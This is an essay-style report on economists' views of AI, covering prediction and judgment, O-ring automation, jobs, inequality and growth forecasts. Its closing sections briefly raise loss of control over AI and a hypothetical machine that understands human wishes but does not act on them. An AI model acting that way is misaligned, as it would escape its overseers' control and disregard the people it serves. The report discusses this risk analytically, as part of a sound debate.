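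Job postings and counts of hospitals that have adopted AI are both limited tests of system change. Job postings show which employers want people with AI skills, but the healthcare executive who now buys his tools would need fewer such people than when he built them, so his organization could use more AI while advertising fewer AI jobs. Adoption counts avoid this problem, but alone they can't distinguish a hospital that has reorganized its care from one that has bought a program for reading scans.

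Canada was an early leader in AI research, and Wyonch reports that Canadians are among the world's most frequent users of generative AI. Yet only about 12 percent of Canadian businesses use AI, and most of those report little change in employment. On the podcast *Canada's Economy, Explained*, Goldfarb said that businesses are "still figuring out what the organization of the future looks like" and warned that hesitation gives foreign competitors time to grow. He also worried about overregulation, particularly from Bill C-27, a proposed law on privacy and AI.

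Wyonch's figures fit the organizational explanation better than the regulatory one. Many firms told surveyors that AI was not relevant to their business, or that they didn't know enough to use it. A firm that looks only for point solutions might easily decide that AI is irrelevant. Some firms that called AI irrelevant may be right, and the theory is not a simple way to distinguish them from firms that lack imagination.

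### What the 2018 book got wrong

The Justified Posteriors hosts asked Goldfarb in 2026 what *Prediction Machines* had got wrong. He said he had not foreseen how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems. The book discussed machine translation, but large language models were "not really" on his radar. The industries the book used as examples of disruption also changed more slowly than he had expected. Self-driving vehicles took much longer to arrive, and "we still have plenty of radiologists around".

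Radiology was also a prominent example in the 2019 chapter. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had declared in 2016 that it was no longer worth training radiologists, but Agrawal and colleagues were more careful. A machine might estimate that a mass in the liver has a 66.6 percent chance of being benign and a 33.3 percent chance of being malignant, but someone must still judge whether to do a biopsy. They left open whether that person would be a radiologist, another doctor or a member of a new profession. The survival of radiologists therefore counts against the book's timing more than against the theory.

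Goldfarb also thinks he emphasized the wrong idea. For several years, he and his co-authors told managers to list the prediction problems in their organizations and then look for the data and judgment to go with them. He now believes the book's most important idea was that people would find unexpected uses for cheap prediction, and he admits that this "kind of got lost". Few people who ask a chatbot to draft a letter think of the task as a prediction problem, though the software works by computational statistics.

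This account is fair, but it also exposes a weakness of the theory. The 2019 chapter defines prediction as using known information to generate new information, which covers nearly everything AI does. Language models could therefore hardly have refuted the theory, and it offered little reason to expect them.

### Bicycles for the mind and geniuses on demand

In 2025, the three economists revised their view of judgment in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (NBER working paper 34034). The title comes from Steve Jobs's phrase for computers. The paper models people who repeatedly improve a task with the help of a "cognitive tool", which replaces some of their skill at carrying out the work. It distinguishes opportunity judgment, the ability to see that something could be started or improved, from payoff judgment, the ability to know which action to take in a given state. Opportunity judgment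 always complements the tool, while payoff judgment may or may not complement it.

Payoff judgment is very close to what the 2019 chapter called "judgment". The theory's best-known claim, that cheap prediction raises the value of judgment, now holds reliably only for people who notice opportunities. The authors use the distinction to explain why computers increased inequality, while studies of AI have found both increases and decreases in inequality.

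*Genius on Demand* (2025), their paper for the 2026 NBER volume *The Economics of Transformative AI*, considers much more powerful AI, which Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has described as a coming "country of geniuses in a data center". In the paper's model, a routine worker answers questions by extrapolating from existing knowledge, while a genius works out new answers from first principles. The mathematician John von Neumann, for example, supposedly solved a famous puzzle instantly by summing an infinite series because he hadn't noticed the shortcut.

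Questions lie on a line from 0 to 1, and people know the answer to only one, in the middle. At a distance *d* from it, the three kinds of worker produce:

- routine worker: 1 − *d*/*q*, and nothing beyond the distance *q*
- human genius: 1 − *η* × *d*²
- AI genius: the same as a human genius, but with a cost *η*ᴬᴵ that is at least as high as *η*

With invented values of 0.4 for *q*, 2 for the human cost and 4 for the AI cost, the formulas give:

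| Distance from what is known | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Before AI, a manager with few geniuses should assign them to questions at a distance of 0.4, the point where routine workers become useless, because a genius adds the most there (0.68). Once AI geniuses are plentiful, the manager should move the human ones to questions at 0.5, where their lead over AI is largest. Routine workers keep their old questions for a while because organizations are slow to change. Later, the manager gives all the routine work to AI, which does better than routine workers at every distance where they can answer at all.

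According to the abstract, this may happen "if AI efficiency approaches human genius efficiency", but the model's condition is easier to meet. AI replaces all routine workers whenever its cost is no more than 1/*q*², which is 6.25 in this example, more than three times the human genius's cost. The condition doesn't depend on the human genius's cost, so AI can be far worse than the best people and still displace everyone who does routine knowledge work.

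That result depends on the strong assumptions that AI geniuses are available in effectively unlimited numbers, that the manager pays only the cost of working out each answer, and that routine workers can't use AI themselves. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that treating AI as an independent worker "may not capture the most promising potential of AI technologies", and they call for models in which people use it as a tool.

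## Views on jobs, inequality and the risks of AI

In 2016, Goldfarb and his co-authors were optimistic about jobs because they expected human judgment to become more valuable as prediction got cheaper. Three years later they were less sure. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that they could not assess AI's net effect on labour, "even in the short run". They described four ways in which cheaper prediction affects workers:

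- A machine takes over a prediction task, as when software picks out the job applicants most likely to do well.
- A machine takes over the decision too. A car that can predict a crash a fraction of a second before the driver could is more useful if it also brakes, because people react slowly.
- People make better decisions. One company's pen-like camera predicts whether brain tissue is cancerous, so that surgeons can remove less healthy tissue.
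- New decisions become possible. In 2019 the three economists could find few examples.

The same software can help one worker and replace another. Gmail's suggested replies save time for an insurance clerk who answers her own mail, but an executive assistant who drafts replies for a boss may lose that task. A US government database lists 29 tasks for radiologists, and image-recognition software directly affects only two of them. Agrawal and colleagues noted that very few of the several hundred AI startups they had seen at the Creative Destruction Lab were building products that clearly replaced labour. This is weak evidence about the effect on jobs, since a startup doesn't control what its customers do with their staff.

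In his 2026 interview with Justified Posteriors, Goldfarb said the model behind this paper was too narrow. He said that in 2019 he and his two coauthors "had no concept of anything but" a model in which machines replace people task by task. This criticism is slightly too harsh, since the paper did treat prediction and decisions as complements, but it didn't explain what workers do with the time a machine saves them.

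### O-ring automation

Gans and Goldfarb (2026) provide that account in *O-Ring Automation*, NBER working paper 34639. The title refers to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In O-ring production, the qualities of the tasks are multiplied together, so one badly done task spoils the whole. Gans and Goldfarb add a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends more time on the others and does them better.

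As an invented example, suppose a worker has one hour for three tasks, the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. Without machines, the worker spends 20 minutes on each task, and output is 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/27, or about 0.037. If a machine of quality *q* does the first task, the worker can spend half an hour on each of the others. Output is then *q* × 1/2 × 1/2, which is higher than before if *q* exceeds 4/27, or about 0.15. The worker's own quality on that task was 0.33, so a free machine is worth using even if it is only half as good as the worker.

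The next task is harder to automate. The worker now does it with a quality of 0.5, and a machine is worth using only if its quality exceeds 0.25. For the last task, the machine's quality must exceed 1, which is the quality a person achieves by spending the whole hour on it.

If machines cost money, they may be worth buying only in pairs. Suppose that each has a quality of 0.5 and costs 0.1 units of output:

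| Machines | Worker's time on each remaining task | Output | Output minus machine costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 minutes | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| 1 | 30 minutes | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 60 minutes | 0.250 | 0.050 |
| 3 | none | 0.125 | −0.175 |

A firm that considered automating one task at a time would buy no machines, even though buying two would be profitable. At a machine quality of 0.48, buying two would also be unprofitable, so a tiny improvement in quality can move a firm from no automation to automating most of the job.

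Gans and Goldfarb conclude that pay can rise under partial automation, because the value of everything the machines do depends on the task a person still performs. They also criticize "exposure" indices, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could affect. Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that the best-known study of this kind found that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 percent of American workers. Goldfarb praised the study's warning that exposure might help or hurt a worker, but complained that people who cite the study forget this warning.

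One of the podcast's hosts, Seth Benzell, doubted that workers can improve at a task by spending more time on it. A doctor with a poor bedside manner may still have one after software takes over diagnosis. Goldfarb replied that doctors would still spend more time with patients, but he thought a new kind of medical professional might be better at this than today's doctors. Patients would benefit from that, but today's doctors would not get the raise that is possible in the model.

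Employment also depends on demand. Imas points out that if ten people make calculators and each becomes ten times as productive, the firm will need only one of them unless customers buy more calculators. He worries most about jobs with few tasks, such as long-haul trucking, where automating the driving removes most of the job. A reader of his article noted that workers in other jobs become more and more valuable until a machine can do their last task, and then lose their jobs suddenly. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans acknowledges a milder version of this problem. Once full automation becomes credible, the employer has an alternative to the worker, and the effect on wages is harder to predict.

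Automation's effect on wages and employment also depends on which tasks it removes. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two clerical jobs full of routine tasks that software could do. Accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent while their numbers fell 32 percent. Inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent while their numbers grew 175 percent. Goldfarb explains the difference by how rare the automated skills are. When a machine takes over the rare skills in a job, more people can do it and it pays less. When a machine takes over the common skills, fewer people can do the remaining work and they earn more. He regards this as the short-run effect, before employers redesign the jobs.

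### What happened when firms adopted AI

Software engineering is a good place to look for bottlenecks because companies log every stage of the work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026, comparing early adopters of AI coding tools with firms that adopted them late or not at all. Coding agents, which can complete long tasks with little supervision, increased the number of lines of code by 30 percent. Yet the firms did not finish significantly more software, and the estimates rule out an increase above 12 percent. The code got held up in review, which took longer and more often ended in a request for changes.

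This supports Gans and Goldfarb's claim that one can't add up the effects of AI task by task. It is less encouraging about the benefits of focus, because in their model a machine frees time for the remaining tasks, but here it made one of those tasks harder. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment either. They can rule out a fall of more than 2.9 percent in the firms' total staff, but only a fall of more than 13.8 percent in the number of engineers, so they could have missed a considerable loss of engineering jobs.

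In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no sign of economy-wide displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed occupations. Employers had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

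The three economists call these findings descriptive, not causal. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. If AI is the cause, the O-ring model must include more than one kind of worker to explain the findings. A firm can stop hiring junior staff if they handle only the tasks that machines can do and senior staff handle the rest, because automation then leaves the juniors nothing else to focus on.

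In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) describe the effects on the labour market as small and somewhat mixed, too little change to settle the matter. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all, and the economists expected most of the transition to come later.

### Should AI augment people instead of replacing them?

Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist who co-wrote the payroll study, and Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics, want people to build a different kind of AI. Brynjolfsson (2022) warns of a "Turing Trap", in which machines that imitate people take away workers' bargaining power and leave them dependent on whoever controls the technology. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, blames automation for much of the rise in American inequality and argues that government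 policy could redirect AI toward shared growth.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *Do we want less automation?*, replied in the journal *Science*, and gave a longer version of their argument in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They accept the first premise of the case for steering AI and dispute the rest:

- *AI researchers try to match human performance.* They agree. Researchers test their systems against people at recognizing images, translating and passing exams.
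- *Machines that do human tasks hurt workers.* They hurt the people who were selling that skill, but they can help everyone who lacked it. London taxi drivers spent years memorizing the city's streets, and then phones gave the same knowledge to anyone with a car. Taxi drivers' wages fell. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber.
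- *Machines that do what people can't do will spread the gains more widely.* Computers and the internet did things that no person could do, and they increased inequality, because they were most useful to educated people who were already doing well. Goldfarb's study of the internet and local wages is part of this evidence.
- *Researchers should therefore aim for augmentation.* They should instead look at whose skills a machine replaces. The best targets may be rare skills that earn very high incomes, such as diagnosis.

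One of their best examples comes from Brynjolfsson's own research, in which an AI suggested what agents in a software company's call centre should say to customers. Agrawal and colleagues class this as automation because the AI did what skilled agents already do, but it helped the least skilled agents most and the best ones hardly at all.

They adapted their formal model from one of Acemoglu's. A job has two tasks, and only skilled workers can do the first one well. Splitting the job between two people wastes some effort, so firms hire only skilled workers, and everyone else is self-employed. Then an AI takes over the first task. In an example with invented numbers, anyone can earn 0.6 in self-employment, and skilled workers earned up to 1 before the AI. If each worker with an AI produces 0.84 after paying for it, unskilled workers' pay can rise from 0.6 to 0.84, while skilled workers' pay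 may fall to 0.84. With two unskilled workers for every skilled one, total pay in the industry rises from at most 1 to 2.52. In Acemoglu's version, all the workers are skilled, so the AI can't bring unskilled workers into the industry, and pay can only fall from 1 to 0.84.

The difference is therefore an assumption about how many people are waiting to enter the profession. Agrawal and colleagues also assume that workers receive the whole 0.84, because labour has become scarce. If firms could hire at 0.6, the unskilled would gain nothing. Agrawal and colleagues admit that the owners of AI might have enough market power to take the gains, which is very close to the danger Brynjolfsson described.

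Automation and augmentation are also hard to tell apart. Agrawal and colleagues say in a footnote that a blurry line strengthens their point, because policymakers can't use it to guide policy. But it also weakens their historical argument. They count computers as augmentation, while acknowledging that many people have called computers automation and that computers displaced bookkeepers and clerks. If computers were automation, the inequality that followed is what Acemoglu would have predicted. The distinction also has some practical use. The payroll study found that young workers' job losses were mostly in occupations where people used AI as a substitute for their own work, and that employment held steady or grew where they used it as a complement. That doesn't refute the taxi argument, which is about people who enter an occupation once its main skill is no longer scarce, but it suggests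 that those entrants had not yet arrived.

The podcast's other host, Andrey Fradkin, thought it was ridiculous to expect governments to know in advance which technologies would augment people. Goldfarb agreed this would be very hard, but said the more plausible proposal was to tax capital more heavily relative to labour, which doesn't require officials to pick technologies. He had no strong opinion on whether that would work.

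### Fast AI and slow growth

Goldfarb expects faster progress in AI than most economists do, but about the same economic growth. The podcast hosts asked him the questions from a survey of economists and then read out the survey's results:

| | Surveyed economists | Goldfarb |
|---|---|---|
| Slow progress by 2030: AI does half of eight-hour coding tasks | 39% | 5–10% |
| Moderate: AI does five-day coding tasks and helps run laboratories | 47% | nearly half |
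| Rapid: AI beats the best people at research and coding, and robots do nearly all physical tasks | 14% | nearly half |
| Annual GDP growth by 2050 | 2.5% | 2–3% |

Goldfarb first gave the slow scenario no chance, then said he should have given it a 5 or 10 percent chance. Events in 2026 support his view of the technology. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research.

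Goldfarb would hardly raise his growth forecast even if he knew the rapid scenario was coming, because he expects bottlenecks. His reasoning resembles the O-ring argument applied to a whole economy. As farming became much more productive, food became cheap and agriculture shrank as a share of GDP. If robots made medicine equally cheap, its share would shrink too, and growth would depend on whatever remained difficult. Jones and Tonetti (2026) also argue in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that such weak links will restrain growth.

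When the hosts asked what the biggest bottleneck would be, Goldfarb said "we'll find out". This answer makes his forecast hard to test before 2050, and the rapid scenario rules out many of the obvious candidates by assumption. He also separates growth from welfare. A cure for cancer might add little to measured GDP and still be wonderful, as antibiotics and flush toilets were. His forecast of 2 to 3 percent growth is therefore compatible with very large changes in how people live.

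Agrawal has publicly called for preparation. In July 2026 he helped organize a statement in which more than 200 researchers and executives said that AI could bring big gains in living standards and "large-scale job displacement". Acemoglu signed it, although he expects AI to have little effect on productivity soon. In *Prominent economists and tech leaders say AI's impact must be studied*, Hemmadi (2026) names several other signatories, but not Goldfarb.

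### The pause letter

In March 2023, a widely circulated petition called for a pause in AI research and included four questions about how AI might affect society. Goldfarb examined these questions as an economist in *Pause artificial intelligence research?*, a 2024 article in the *Canadian Journal of Economics*, and in a talk with the same title.

The first question was whether to let machines flood the public with propaganda and untruth. In his slides for the talk, *Pause Artificial Intelligence Research?*, Goldfarb says that the economics are more complicated than the popular discussion suggests and that there is little research. He lists three topics: the "babbling equilibrium", a game theory term for a situation in which messages carry no information and everyone ignores them; new tools for verifying what is real; and motivated reasoning, people's tendency to believe what suits them.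 He leaves open what happens when convincing fakes are easy to make.

Goldfarb responds to the question of whether to automate away all the jobs with a slide that reads "Wrong question!" He separates employment (whether people can find fulfilling ways to spend their time) from income (whether they can get a stable and fair share of what machines produce). The article finds "no ambiguity on whether there will be jobs" and little about long-term productivity growth if AI spreads widely, but substantial ambiguity about inequality. The certainty about jobs is less reassuring than it sounds, because it comes from economic models and doesn't extend to what the jobs will pay.

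The petition also included a question about nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Goldfarb's slides quote an economic answer, in which people start out owning some scarce resources, such as land, whose price would rise as machines competed for them. If the law prevented people from selling these resources, they could keep using them and "remain viable". This answer assumes that the machines would obey property law.

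That assumption fails if people lose control of the machines, the remaining question in the petition. In the article's abstract, Goldfarb mentions existential risk as one reason for the petition, but the conclusions he reports there are about jobs, growth and inequality. His closing list of open questions covers productivity, inequality, fakes and market power, but not loss of control. Economists can analyse that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction and asks when society should continue with AI and when it should stop. The choice is no longer hypothetical, since Anthropic and OpenAI both paused or delayed some training in 2026.

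### Judgment in war and the goals of machines

In *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in the journal *International Security*, Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay argued that AI will make people more important in war, because prediction needs good data and clear judgment, and both are often missing in war. They expected armies that adopt AI to become more complicated, and their enemies to attack the data and judgment that the machines depend on. This would lead to more confusion and friction rather than quick wars between robots.

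In the 2026 interview, Goldfarb worried about a concentration of judgment. AI companies decide which errors are worth fixing, and those decisions affect everyone who uses their models, so a few people could gain "extraordinary power". He insisted that people would remain responsible for such choices and couldn't blame the AI, though he granted that responsibility is harder to assign when models keep learning after release.

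Goldfarb argues that machines will always need human judgment, on the explicit assumption that the machines' "goals are to help humans". Many alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, doubt that capable systems will have such goals unless someone solves difficult technical problems first. A machine with other goals might understand what humans want but have no reason to act on it.
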